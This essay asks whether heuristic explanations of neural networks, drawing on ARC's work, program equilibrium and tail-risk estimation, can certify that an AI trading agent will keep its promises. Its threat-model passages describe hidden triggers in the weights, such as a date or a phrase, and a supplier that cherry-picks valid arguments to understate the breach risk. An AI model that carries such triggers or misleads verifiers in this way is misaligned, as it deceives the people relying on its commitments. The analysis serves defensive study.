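# Can a heuristic explanation of a neural network certify that an adversarial agent will keep its commitment?

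## The promise, the parties and the probability that matters

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from game theory. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that it will follow through. An honest seller can make a commitment that nobody believes, and a good swindler can be believed without being committed to anything. Legal contracts are the familiar way to make a commitment that others will believe. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a contract as a conditional commitment, since each side binds itself to honour it on condition that the other side does too.

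When a software agent run by a neural network makes the promise, the other side can ask to see the mechanism that will make the decision, which no human could hand over. The party supplying the agent provides the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input, and an explanation of why the network will keep the promise. If the explanation is heuristic, it gives a best estimate of how often the network would break the promise, and further facts about the network can overturn that estimate. How much the estimate is worth depends a good deal on who helped produce it, because the supplier may want to deceive.

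### Promises that a program can read

The idea that an agent's program could serve as its promise is older than the current generation of AI. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) develops it for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A cooperator gets *a* if the other player also cooperates and *b* if the other defects. A defector gets *c* against a cooperator and *d* against another defector, with *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get *d*, though both would prefer *a*.

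Now let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most d, which is less than a. Neither player can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. He also proves that in any game, players can use programs in this way to reach every feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

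Checking for identical text is a crude way to judge whether an agent will keep a promise. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents with the same rule, one written in C++ and the other in Python, will defect against each other. Later researchers therefore designed programs that cooperate only if they find a proof that the other program will cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count model weights, ordinary code and company bylaws among the things that could serve as programs in this setting. But they determine outcomes only for programs a few lines long, and the machine-checked theory behind those results already runs to about 159,000 lines.

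A large neural network is another matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, remark that proofs about what an opponent will do may be "difficult or impossible" to find when its program is as hard to interpret as a big neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, make a similar complaint about weights, which they regard as too many and too unstructured for another agent to make sense of. They add that no general procedure can verify arbitrary programs, a consequence of Rice's theorem. (That theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds for one fixed network with finitely many possible inputs, where in principle one could try them all. The trouble there is the number of inputs.)

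One option is to have language models write policies as readable source code, so that the network doesn't make the decisions itself. Lin and colleagues do this, as do Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, who found both cooperative and deceptive programs among the results. This doesn't help with an agent whose network makes each decision directly. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation. In the simplest program of this kind, an agent cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The small probability stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. This approach is attractive because it works without anyone having to understand the opponent, but the agent learns only how the opponent behaved in the run it simulated.

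### Payment first, delivery later

Suppose a trading agent sells goods and promises to deliver them after the buyer pays. The supplier is the party that provides the agent's network and makes the promise, and the counterparty is the buyer, who has to decide whether to rely on that promise. Hammond and colleagues mention a malicious deal with the same order of moves, in which a hacker extracts more from ransomware if victims believe they will get their data back once they pay.

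Real markets have ways to reduce this risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, among other controls, smart contracts that enforce a promise automatically, records of an agent's past conduct, and cancellation periods for high-value commitments. Each has gaps. A cancelled deal unwinds only at human speed, and a bad record means little if the agent can return under a new identity. Suppose that the stake exceeds what these controls cover, and that the counterparty must rely on what it can learn about the network. Suppose also that the network it can inspect is the one that will run the sale. This last assumption could fail, since Hammond and colleagues warn that deployers might claim to run one kind of agent and run another, in which case studying the wrong weights would not help.

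The counterparty gains g if the agent delivers and loses l if it does not. If it walks away, it gets nothing and loses nothing. Write p for the breach probability, meaning the chance that the network breaks the promise on an input drawn from a stated distribution of inputs, the reference distribution. An input here is everything the network receives about a sale: the order, the price, the date, the messages so far. If the actual sale comes from that distribution, relying on the promise brings on average

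(1 − p)g − pl.

This is positive when p(g + l) < g, so the counterparty should rely on the promise when

p < g/(g + l).

With g = 1 and l = 99 the threshold is 1%. At a breach probability of 0.5% the counterparty makes 0.5 per deal on average, and at 2% it loses 1. The threshold falls roughly in proportion as the possible loss grows, and with l = 999,999 it stands at one in a million. (A buyer who could not survive the loss would want a lower threshold still; the formula treats a unit lost as exactly as bad as a unit gained is good.)

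Since the formula is linear in p, a counterparty that does not know p can use its expected value. A small suspicion of fraud can therefore outweigh everything the counterparty knows about honest malfunction. Suppose a buyer is 98% sure that the network always delivers, and gives the other 2% to the possibility that the supplier has rigged it to keep the money on this particular order. The expected value of p is then 2%, and at these stakes the buyer should decline.

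Rates as low as one in a million also matter for smaller purchases when there are many of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. If copies of one trading agent handled a billion sales a day, a breach rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand broken promises daily.

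### What a clean test record buys

The obvious thing to do with the network is to try it out. The counterparty draws n simulated sales independently from the reference distribution, runs the network on each, and sees it deliver every time. If the true breach probability is p, a record that clean has probability (1 − p)^n. To find out how large p could be before the record becomes an implausible piece of luck, set

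(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about ln 20, which is 2.996. Hence n clean trials bound the breach probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

So 300 clean trials reach the 1% threshold, and a threshold of one in a million takes about 3 million. At one simulated sale per second, the first test takes five minutes and the second about five weeks. Together, the two formulas imply that the counterparty needs about 3(g + l)/g clean trials, so the number of trials grows linearly with the stake.

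The 95% figure means that a network with a breach probability at or above the bound would produce such a record at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this network has a 95% chance of being below the bound, nor does it give the counterparty's average p, which the decision rule requires. If the counterparty started out thinking every value of p equally likely, its average after 300 clean trials would be 1/302, about a third of a percent and well below the threshold. But that is a strange starting assumption when the supplier may be cheating. A cheat who expects tests will build a network that passes them, so a clean record, however long, does little to reduce the probability of such a network.

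The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, stresses that a failure too rare to show up in random sampling can become much more likely once the inputs shift, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A trading agent built on that pattern would deliver on any number of test orders with earlier dates. Its breach probability over those orders might really be zero, and the 3/n bound would be correct and beside the point. (A supplier who can influence which orders reach the agent has an even easier time of it.)

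### From a developer's check to a buyer's

These limits on testing are one reason to look inside the network. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers an AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. A second program, the detector, flags the action if it would be catastrophic. If the probability of a flag is very low for projects drawn from a given distribution, even billions of samples may contain no failure, so ARC hopes to estimate that probability from structure in the network instead. In a sale, the input would be an order, the detector would flag goods that were not sent, and the same probability would be the breach probability. The sale may be easier in one respect, because a missing parcel is fairly easy to define, whereas ARC admits that it does not know how to build a catastrophe detector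 with the properties it needs.

But the engineering assistant belongs to the people checking it, and most work on such estimates is meant for a developer in that position. Applying that work to a buyer and a possibly dishonest seller is an inference, and the buyer lacks some of what makes the developer's position tolerable.

A developer can watch the network being trained. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives its writer's own views and not those of the whole organisation, sets out a plan in which the developer monitors training, records structure as it enters the weights, uses it to improve an estimate of how often the model will fail, and then trains the model to lower that estimate. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer of the finished code learns nothing beyond its input-output behaviour.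 The writer concedes that if someone did this to a network's weights, standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case, so he proposes watching the training. The counterparty receives only the finished weights, and any training records it asked for would also come from the supplier.

The developer also needs less precision. The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate is enough to expose a system that is only pretending to be safe, because a system that sometimes causes a catastrophe on purpose will do so far more often than one that could only cause it by accident. The counterparty, by contrast, has to compare its estimate with a fixed threshold, g/(g + l), and near that threshold an error by a factor of ten can lead to the wrong decision. A supplier who knows the stakes could aim for a breach rate just above the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the developer can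 retrain the system, while the counterparty can usually only refuse the deal.

Neither of these differences says which part of the evidence the supplier has touched, and the answer changes what can go wrong.

Sometimes the supplier shapes only the explanation. It takes a network that a neutral party trained for other purposes and argues that the network will deliver. Nobody has put anything in the weights to fool the buyer, but the supplier may mention every feature that favours delivery and leave out the rest.

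In other deals the supplier only trains or edits the weights. The counterparty, or an auditor it trusts, looks for the explanation, so nobody has slanted it. But the weights may conceal a trigger, such as a date or an odd phrase in an order, that makes the network keep the money, and the honest auditor may never find it.

Deals are hardest when the supplier shapes both the network and the explanation. It can then train the network with the explanation in mind, and search through many pairs until it finds one that looks reassuring but still lets it cheat.

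A supplier has every reason to claim that it had no influence on the network, and the counterparty can sometimes check this claim. If the neutral party has published its weights, the counterparty can compare them with the supplier's file, much like the comparison in Tennenholtz's program, to see whether the supplier changed anything. The comparison does not show why the supplier picked that network from all the published ones, and if there are enough to choose from, the choice itself gives the supplier a mild influence over the network.

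## What a heuristic explanation is and how it differs from a proof

Whoever writes the explanation, the counterparty has to turn it into a number to compare with g/(g + l). A proof would make that easy. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof, and answers "true", "false" or "don't know". If the verifier accepts a proof that the network delivers on every possible order, the breach probability is zero, no matter who wrote the proof.

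*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a heuristic estimator, a program for evaluating arguments that fall short of proof. It takes a quantity X and a set Π of arguments about X, and returns a best guess, written here as Ẽ(X | Π). In a sale, X would be the breach probability. The estimator returns a number even with no arguments and revises it as arguments come in, whereas the verifier returns no result until someone finds a proof. The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single one settles the matter. If the supplier points out a reason to expect delivery and an auditor points out a reason to doubt it, the estimate should reflect both.

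In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. An unknown digit averages 4.5, so the default estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Proving that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 returns it to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

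The sum was a fixed number, and the estimate was uncertain only because the calculation was unfinished. The breach probability is also a fixed number for given weights and a given reference distribution, but nobody has enough computing time to find it. The first argument in the example was correct, yet it moved the estimate away from the truth. The estimator does not search for arguments, so its output is only as good as the set it receives, and in a sale the supplier or the auditor chooses that set.

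### Six properties and no estimator that has them all

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have.

- A constant gets its own value: Ẽ(c | Π) = c.
- Estimates add up. For constants a and b, Ẽ(aX + bY | Π) = aẼ(X | Π) + bẼ(Y | Π).
- Estimates respect proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π* such that Ẽ(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every set Π that contains π*.
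- An irrelevant argument changes nothing. If π* has no bearing on X, then Ẽ(X | π*, Π) = Ẽ(X | Π).
- Order and repetition make no difference. If Π and Π′ contain the same arguments, then Ẽ(X | Π) = Ẽ(X | Π′).
- Unrelated quantities multiply. If nothing in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY | Π) = Ẽ(X | Π) × Ẽ(Y | Π).

The last of these properties is the presumption of independence. This property and the fourth are still informal because nobody has defined "related" or "irrelevant" precisely enough for a program to use.

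The buyer's decision rule depends on the second property. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately bad estimator that lacks it. The estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint between the best upper bound and the best lower bound. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The best provable bounds on AB are 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2, though 1/4 would be the sensible guess. The estimator also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they sum to 1, but their estimates sum to 2. With an estimator like that, the estimated chances of delivery and breach need not sum to 1, and the buyer's expected profit would depend on which of the two it asked for.

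In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still called the heuristic estimator a hypothetical algorithm. They proposed a further requirement, that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If Π′ is a part of Π, then

Ẽ(Ẽ(X | Π) | Π′) = Ẽ(X | Π′).

In a sale, this would mean that if the arguments so far make it foreseeable that the next one will raise the estimated breach probability, the estimate should be higher now. But a programmer could satisfy the equation by adding a special case for expressions of this form. The researchers therefore tried requiring that errors average out over a stated distribution of similar problems. They tested this idea on two problems and judged it unlikely to succeed. In one test, an estimator that met the condition sometimes gave a negative estimate for a quantity that had to be positive.

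Someone may have found a satisfactory estimator since October 2024, but a counterparty in 2026 should still ask which algorithm produced the supplier's estimate and which of the six properties that algorithm lacks.

### A circuit with a shared input

The easiest place to see the presumption of independence go wrong is a small Boolean circuit, which combines inputs of 0 or 1 through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. Christiano and colleagues draw a circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and ask how often it outputs 1. Its last gate is an XOR whose inputs come from two AND gates.

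The simplest estimator treats the two inputs of every gate as independent and works through the gates in order. It arrives at a probability of 3/8 for each AND gate. The XOR outputs 1 when one of them is on and the other off, so the estimate for the whole circuit is

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64.

The circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true value is 2/8, or 16/64.

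The gap exists because the AND gates share an input and therefore tend to be on together. If they were independent, both would be on 9/64 of the time. They are actually both on 16/64 of the time, and the XOR then outputs 0. (One such circuit feeds z₁ XOR z₃ to both AND gates, with z₁ OR z₂ as the other input to one gate and z₂ OR z₃ as the other input to the second.) Pointing out this correlation would be an argument in the estimator's sense. With the correct figure for how often both gates are on, the estimate becomes 24/64 + 24/64 − 2 × 16/64 = 16/64.

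If an output of 1 meant that the agent keeps the buyer's money, overlooking the shared input would hurt the supplier, because it nearly doubles the estimated probability of breach. In a different circuit, the same mistake could as easily help the supplier. If the last gate were an AND, the presumption of independence would put the probability of breach at 9/64, about 14%, when the true rate is 25%.

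### Means, covariances and cumulants

Neural networks compute with numbers rather than single bits, so Christiano and colleagues also study arithmetic circuits, where each gate adds or multiplies two values. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Mean propagation, the counterpart of the method above, adds the estimated means at a sum, which introduces no new error, and multiplies them at a product, which is right only if the two values are uncorrelated. For example, if z is an input, its mean is 0, so the method estimates the mean of z × z as 0, when the true mean is 1.

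Covariance propagation repairs this by also tracking the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two values rise and fall together. The mean of a product xy is then

μ(x)μ(y) + Cov(x, y).

The factors of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation gives 0 for the mean of the product. But both factors contain z₂, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1. Covariance propagation includes this term and gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

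A later gate may need the covariance of xy with some third value w. That depends on how all three interact, and the pairwise covariances do not determine it. So the method needs another default, and assumes that the three values follow a joint normal distribution, which gives

Cov(xy, w) = μ(y)Cov(x, w) + μ(x)Cov(y, w).

Cumulants extend the idea to larger groups of values. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three variables it is what remains of the average of their product after one subtracts everything that means and covariances account for:

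κ(X, Y, Z) = E(XYZ) − E(X)E(Y)E(Z) − Cov(X, Y)E(Z) − Cov(X, Z)E(Y) − Cov(Y, Z)E(X).

Cumulant propagation carries the cumulants of some groups of variables through the circuit and sets all other cumulants to zero. A large network has too many groups to track them all, so someone has to choose. In this method, a heuristic argument is a list of the groups worth tracking, and several people can combine their arguments by merging their lists.

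Christiano and colleagues find that cumulant propagation has five of the six properties and lacks respect for proofs. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and also between Y and Z. Suppose that nobody has listed the pair X and Z, so that its covariance counts as 0. Multiplying out the square gives

E((X − 2Y + Z)²) = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z),

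and the estimate is −1.2, though no square can be negative. Two variables that both follow Y so closely must also be correlated with each other. A natural guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the estimate to a possible value, 0.42. For pairs this kind of repair costs a tolerable amount of extra computation. For larger groups, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

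When they apply the method to Boolean circuits, the same weakness produces probabilities below 0 or above 1. They dislike rounding a negative estimate up to 0, because that discards the information behind the estimate and gives the most extreme value possible. A counterparty has even more reason to dislike it, because a supplier who rounds a negative breach probability to 0 seems to promise that the network will never breach its commitment, when the estimate was negative only because the list left out a correlation that matters.

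### Chance and defeasibility

Even an estimator with all six properties would not give a guarantee. Christiano and colleagues use prime numbers to explain why. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we presume that whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability of about 1/ln²N, and the expected number of such pairs up to N is about N/ln²N. This grows without limit as N grows, so the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many such pairs and which nobody has proved.

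One kind of uncertainty about such an estimate is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 each pair has a probability of about 1/100, so one would expect about one pair of twin primes, and finding none or a few would be no great shock. (There are four, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009.)

The other kind is defeasibility, which means that someone may notice a relation that completely changes the estimate. The same reasoning applied to pairs of primes (x, x + 1) again gives N/ln²N pairs and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimator's probability was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct, because it covers only chance, given the structure that people have pointed out so far, and not what they may notice later.

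Later discoveries often change a heuristic estimate only slightly. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the expected number by about 30%. For the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in positive whole numbers, a first heuristic argument gives a 2.8% chance of a solution, and successive corrections move that to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. But for a³ + b³ = c³, the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, when there is none. A search of all values up to a million would find nothing, but that alone wouldn't be alarming, since the heuristic argument gives a 5% chance of that result. The estimate is overturned by an identity that generates larger solutions from smaller ones, which is much harder to spot than the fact that every second number is even. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are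 none at all.

A counterparty that reads an estimate as a guarantee makes the mistake of the consecutive primes. Suppose that the stakes put its threshold at one in a million and that the explanation yields a breach probability of one in a billion. The counterparty thinks there is a 5% chance that the explanation has missed something important, and that the breach probability would then be one in 10,000. As with the buyer's small suspicion of fraud, the doubt dominates the average:

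0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

five times the threshold. A supplier who improved the estimate to one in a trillion would leave the decision where it was. Everything depends on the 5%, which the estimator does not supply. The counterparty has to judge it from how hard people have looked for further structure, and from who did the looking.

Testing can lower the 5%, but only to a point. Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand random trials with the same result are more convincing than a heuristic estimate that points the same way, because no overlooked consideration can undermine the trials. Very low rates, however, take too many trials to measure. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, and a thousand trials would usually miss even the one-in-10,000 event that worries this buyer.

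### Why ARC does not ask for a proof

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two reasons why requiring a proof is unrealistic for large networks, even though a proof would eliminate defeasibility.

The first concerns error terms. The parts of a network affect one another in many ways, most of them incidental to what the network does. Someone writing a proof has to bound each of these effects at its worst. Suppose a thousand incidental effects each push the network's decision by 0.01 in one direction or the other, and the agent delivers as long as the total push stays below 1. In the worst case they all push the same way and the total is 10, so the proof fails. If the directions are independent, the total is typically around 0.3, and it exceeds 1 in either direction less than 0.2% of the time.

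Checking every input would avoid loose bounds, but the proof would be impossibly long. A one-line proof, at the other extreme, shows only that the network is right at least 0% of the time. Researchers wrote compact proofs about a small network, with lengths between these extremes, and found that shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

The second reason is that an absence of structure is hard to prove. Nearly everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, as they would be if the digits behaved like random ones, but no one has proved it. ARC finds the same difficulty inside networks that classify images. Researchers have traced how a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, they would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal from the first. In practice they assume no such "anti-curve detector" exists until somebody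 points one out.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table. If we treat the balls as independent, we can estimate that each is about equally likely to be on either half after twenty seconds. Proving such an estimate for a large physical system would require showing that its particles are unlikely to organise themselves into something alive.

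Unlike a proof, which must cover every structure that might exist, a heuristic explanation assumes that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. ARC hopes that a thorough search for structure will be enough to make this guess robust.

This argument is convincing about how much work proofs take, but less convincing as a reason for a counterparty to presume independence by default. A dishonest supplier has a motive to train a network in which the thousand small effects line up on one particular order, whereas nobody gains from a surplus of zeros in π or has a motive to hide an anti-curve detector in an ordinary image classifier. A counterparty that presumes the effects are independent is assuming that the supplier hasn't trained such a network, which is what it was worried about.

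### The max-of-k model

When nobody is hiding anything, the default can work very well, at least in a small network. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has one layer and a single attention head, the component that determines how much weight each input receives. The network reads ten different whole numbers between 1 and 64 and has learned to pick out the largest. It outputs a probability for each of the 64 possible answers. Wu estimates the network's soft accuracy, which is the probability it gives to the right answer, averaged over random inputs. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to check individually.

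Wu makes a separate estimate for each possible maximum and then takes a weighted average. For each estimate, he first works out the distributions of the raw attention scores for the largest number and for the others. This step is exact apart from rounding, since he stores each distribution as ten values, one for each tenth of it. He then uses the presumption of independence to estimate how the network converts raw scores into shares of attention. Each share depends on all ten scores, and Wu treats these as independent draws. He makes the same kind of assumption when the shares combine with other terms into a final score for each answer, and again when the network turns the final scores into probabilities. The whole calculation takes about three seconds.

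For the fully trained network, the estimate is 0.99992 and the true value is 0.99990. ARC points out that the heuristic estimates are much closer to the network's real accuracy than the compact proofs' lower bounds are, because Wu approximates the error terms that a proof would have to bound.

A buyer would care more about the failure rate. The method estimates it at 8 in 100,000, about a fifth below the true rate of 10 in 100,000. That is accurate enough unless the threshold is close to those figures. The method does worse on less accurate networks. Wu made a hundred damaged copies by adding random noise to every parameter, and his estimates of their accuracy were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. In the sale with a threshold of 1%, an error of that size would make the estimate too unreliable to base the decision on, and it favours the supplier. Some of the error may come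 from the coarse rounding, since dividing the distributions more finely consistently lowered the estimates. Wu also leaves open how to apply the method to one specific input, which a buyer with one specific order would most want to do.

Wu writes that he isn't worried about having cherry-picked his explanation, because it has few parameters he could have adjusted and he did not use the accuracy of the estimates to decide how to change the method. Readers can check the first reason but have to take his word for the second. That seems fine for a researcher with nothing to sell, but a supplier could give the same assurance, and the counterparty could not tell how many other explanations the supplier had tried first.

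## Explanations selected by the party with an interest in the answer

A supplier that has tried many explanations can mislead the counterparty without lying about any of them. Even if a neutral party trained the network and the counterparty can check every argument it receives, the supplier can cherry-pick by presenting only the valid arguments that move the estimate in the direction it wants.

Proofs don't have this weakness, because what a proof establishes is true however many others the supplier threw away. To get the same protection for heuristic arguments, an estimator would need a further property, that no valid argument ever makes an estimate worse:

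|Ẽ(X | π*, Π) − X| ≤ |Ẽ(X | Π) − X|.

Christiano and colleagues (2022) leave this property off their list because they don't expect even an ideal reasoner to have it. In their example of estimating the sum of twenty decimal digits, a correct proof about the first digit moved the estimate away from the true total. An honest researcher will occasionally come across a misleading argument like this by chance, but they warn that someone who looks for such arguments will usually find them.

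### Sums that do not settle

The appendix to the same paper works through increasingly severe cases, each concerning a sum whose terms are unknown until computed. An argument is the computation of one term, and the estimate is the total of the terms computed so far, since the remaining terms average zero.

Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each independently 0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability. Its standard deviation is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, so the sum is probably within 0.2 of zero. A supplier who wants a low estimate can show only the roughly 5,000 negative terms, which lowers the estimate to about −5. That is 50 standard deviations below the expected sum, even though every term the supplier showed is correct. If an auditor responds with 1,000 positive terms, the estimate rises only to about −4, and it takes nearly all 5,000 to bring it back to zero.

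When a sum has infinitely many terms, someone who chooses which terms to reveal may be able to keep the estimate wrong indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues consider the sum of f(x)/x^s over all positive integers x, where f(x) is 1 or −1 with equal probability and s is a constant between 1/2 and 1. For s = 2/3, the sum is almost certainly finite, with a variance of about 3.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. If the estimator is shown only the positive terms among the first million, its estimate is near 149. However many terms it has already received, enough terms of either sign remain to push the estimate arbitrarily high or low.

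The natural remedy is to let an opponent reply. In a sale, an auditor might argue for a high breach probability while the supplier argues for a low one. Christiano and colleagues show that taking turns doesn't fix the problem. They change f(x) so that it is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which still averages zero. One debater shows the 2s in order, the other shows the −1s in order, and each reveals one term per exchange. The kth 2 turns up near x = 3k and the kth −1 near x = 1.5k, so exchange k changes the estimate by about

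2/(3k)^s − 1/(1.5k)^s = ((2 − 2^s)/3^s) × 1/k^s.

The −1s are more common, so the debater who shows them can draw on earlier terms, which carry more weight. Their weight is greater by a factor of 2^s, but when s is below 1 this is less than the factor of 2 by which the other debater's terms are larger. For s = 2/3, the constant in front of 1/k^s is about 0.198. The estimate reaches about 5.5 after a thousand exchanges and about 59 after a million, and it grows without limit even though both debaters tell the truth and have the same number of turns. The true sum has a standard deviation of about 2.7.

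A breach probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but an estimate confined to a fixed range can still be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues show this by returning to the series of plus and minus ones with s = 2/3. They cut off its running total at −1 and 1 and estimate the limit superior, the highest level to which the result keeps returning. If the estimator is first given the negative terms among the first 300,000 or so, which add up to −100, the remaining terms have less than a 1% chance of ever lifting the total above −1, so the estimate is close to −1. Adding the positive terms among the first 2.4 million brings the total up to about 100, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Someone can always find further terms that reverse it again. The provable range limits the error, but here the error is almost as large as the range, which for a breach probability would be the difference between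 an agent that always delivers and one that never does.

### Is a breach probability well behaved?

Christiano and colleagues reply to their own examples that the trouble currently seems confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. They don't have a definition, but they guess that well-behaved quantities have something like absolute convergence, and they find it disappointing that a provable range isn't enough. A series converges absolutely if its sum stays finite when every minus sign becomes a plus. In the series ±1/2, ±1/4, ±1/8 and so on, once the first ten terms are included, selecting among the rest can change the total by less than 0.001, whatever their signs.

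What they hope to find is an argument whose estimate withstands any additions. In their Equation 1, an argument π supports the value μ in this way if

Ẽ(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π,

including sets in which every other argument was chosen to mislead. How close is close enough depends on the quantity. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and by a heuristic argument the chance that all of them are zero is 2⁻²⁵⁶. It is easy to find arguments that shift this estimate by about that much again, but a shift of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major event in cryptanalysis. Christiano and colleagues intend the equation as a test for estimators, to be run on many quantities with convincing informal estimates. Some of these would have to stay secret, since a designer could otherwise write the expected answers into the estimator. In 2022 they believed that every fully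 precise estimator then available would also accept spurious arguments.

This property would be excellent for a counterparty, but it is very demanding. Suppose that the estimator respects proofs, and consider an exhaustive check of every order the agent could receive. Nobody could carry out this check, but it exists as an argument, and it fixes the estimate at the true breach probability. If a set contains both π and the check, the estimate must be close to μ because of π and equal to the true probability because of the check, so μ must be close to the true probability. An explanation that satisfied Equation 1 would therefore be as good as a measurement, and showing that an explanation satisfies it is about as hard as establishing the breach probability itself. In practice, the counterparty would learn only that certain people had looked for an argument that overturned the estimate and had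 not found one.

A breach probability is an average, over orders, of a number that is 1 when the agent breaches and 0 when it delivers, so it has no negative terms to cancel the positive ones. If the supplier's arguments consisted of individual orders on which the agent delivers, each argument could move the estimate by at most that order's share of the reference distribution.

But a heuristic explanation points to structure inside the network, where some contributions are positive and others are negative. Suppose that the agent adds up 100 internal signals and keeps the buyer's money when the total exceeds 30. Over the reference distribution, the signals are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. About half of the pairs have a covariance of 0.04, and the rest have a covariance of −0.04. The covariances nearly cancel, so the total has a variance of about 100 and a standard deviation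 of about 10. A breach requires a total more than about three standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 0.13% of the time.

There are 4,950 pairs of signals. A supplier using sparse covariance propagation, which counts every unlisted covariance as zero, lists 1,000 of the negative ones. All of them are correct. The estimated variance is then

100 − 2 × 1,000 × 0.04 = 20,

which puts the limit of 30 at 6.7 standard deviations and the estimated breach probability at about one in 100 billion. The supplier has understated the risk by a factor of roughly a hundred million, without a single false statement.

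In this example, a complete list of pairs would satisfy Equation 1, because normal variables have no higher cumulants for anyone to bring up later, and the list is short enough to check. In a real network, such an argument might be too long to check. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs and 170 billion groups of three, and a supplier can choose among all of them. Christiano and colleagues do not show that a list of manageable length can determine a trained network's breach probability. Until someone does, a counterparty has no good reason to assume that one can.

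### What silence tells a sceptical buyer

So far the estimator has taken each argument at face value. The counterparty can estimate the sum much more accurately by considering why the supplier chose these arguments. Suppose the counterparty knows that the supplier computed all 10,000 terms of the finite sum and disclosed every negative one. Then the undisclosed terms must be positive, and the counterparty can get the exact sum by counting.

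The same reasoning corrects the estimate in the debate that ended at 59. After a million exchanges, one side has shown every 2 up to about x = 3,000,000, while the other has shown the −1s only up to about 1,500,000. A reader who knows that both sides went in order can infer that the missing terms between those two points are −1s. Including them removes the surplus of 59 almost exactly, and the remaining uncertainty, from terms beyond three million, has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The transcript contained nearly all the information needed, but the estimator could not use it. Christiano and colleagues agree. They write that when someone has picked an argument because it gives the highest estimate, the reader should also take into account that no stronger argument turned up, and that an estimator that assumes nothing about how people selected the arguments can't do this.

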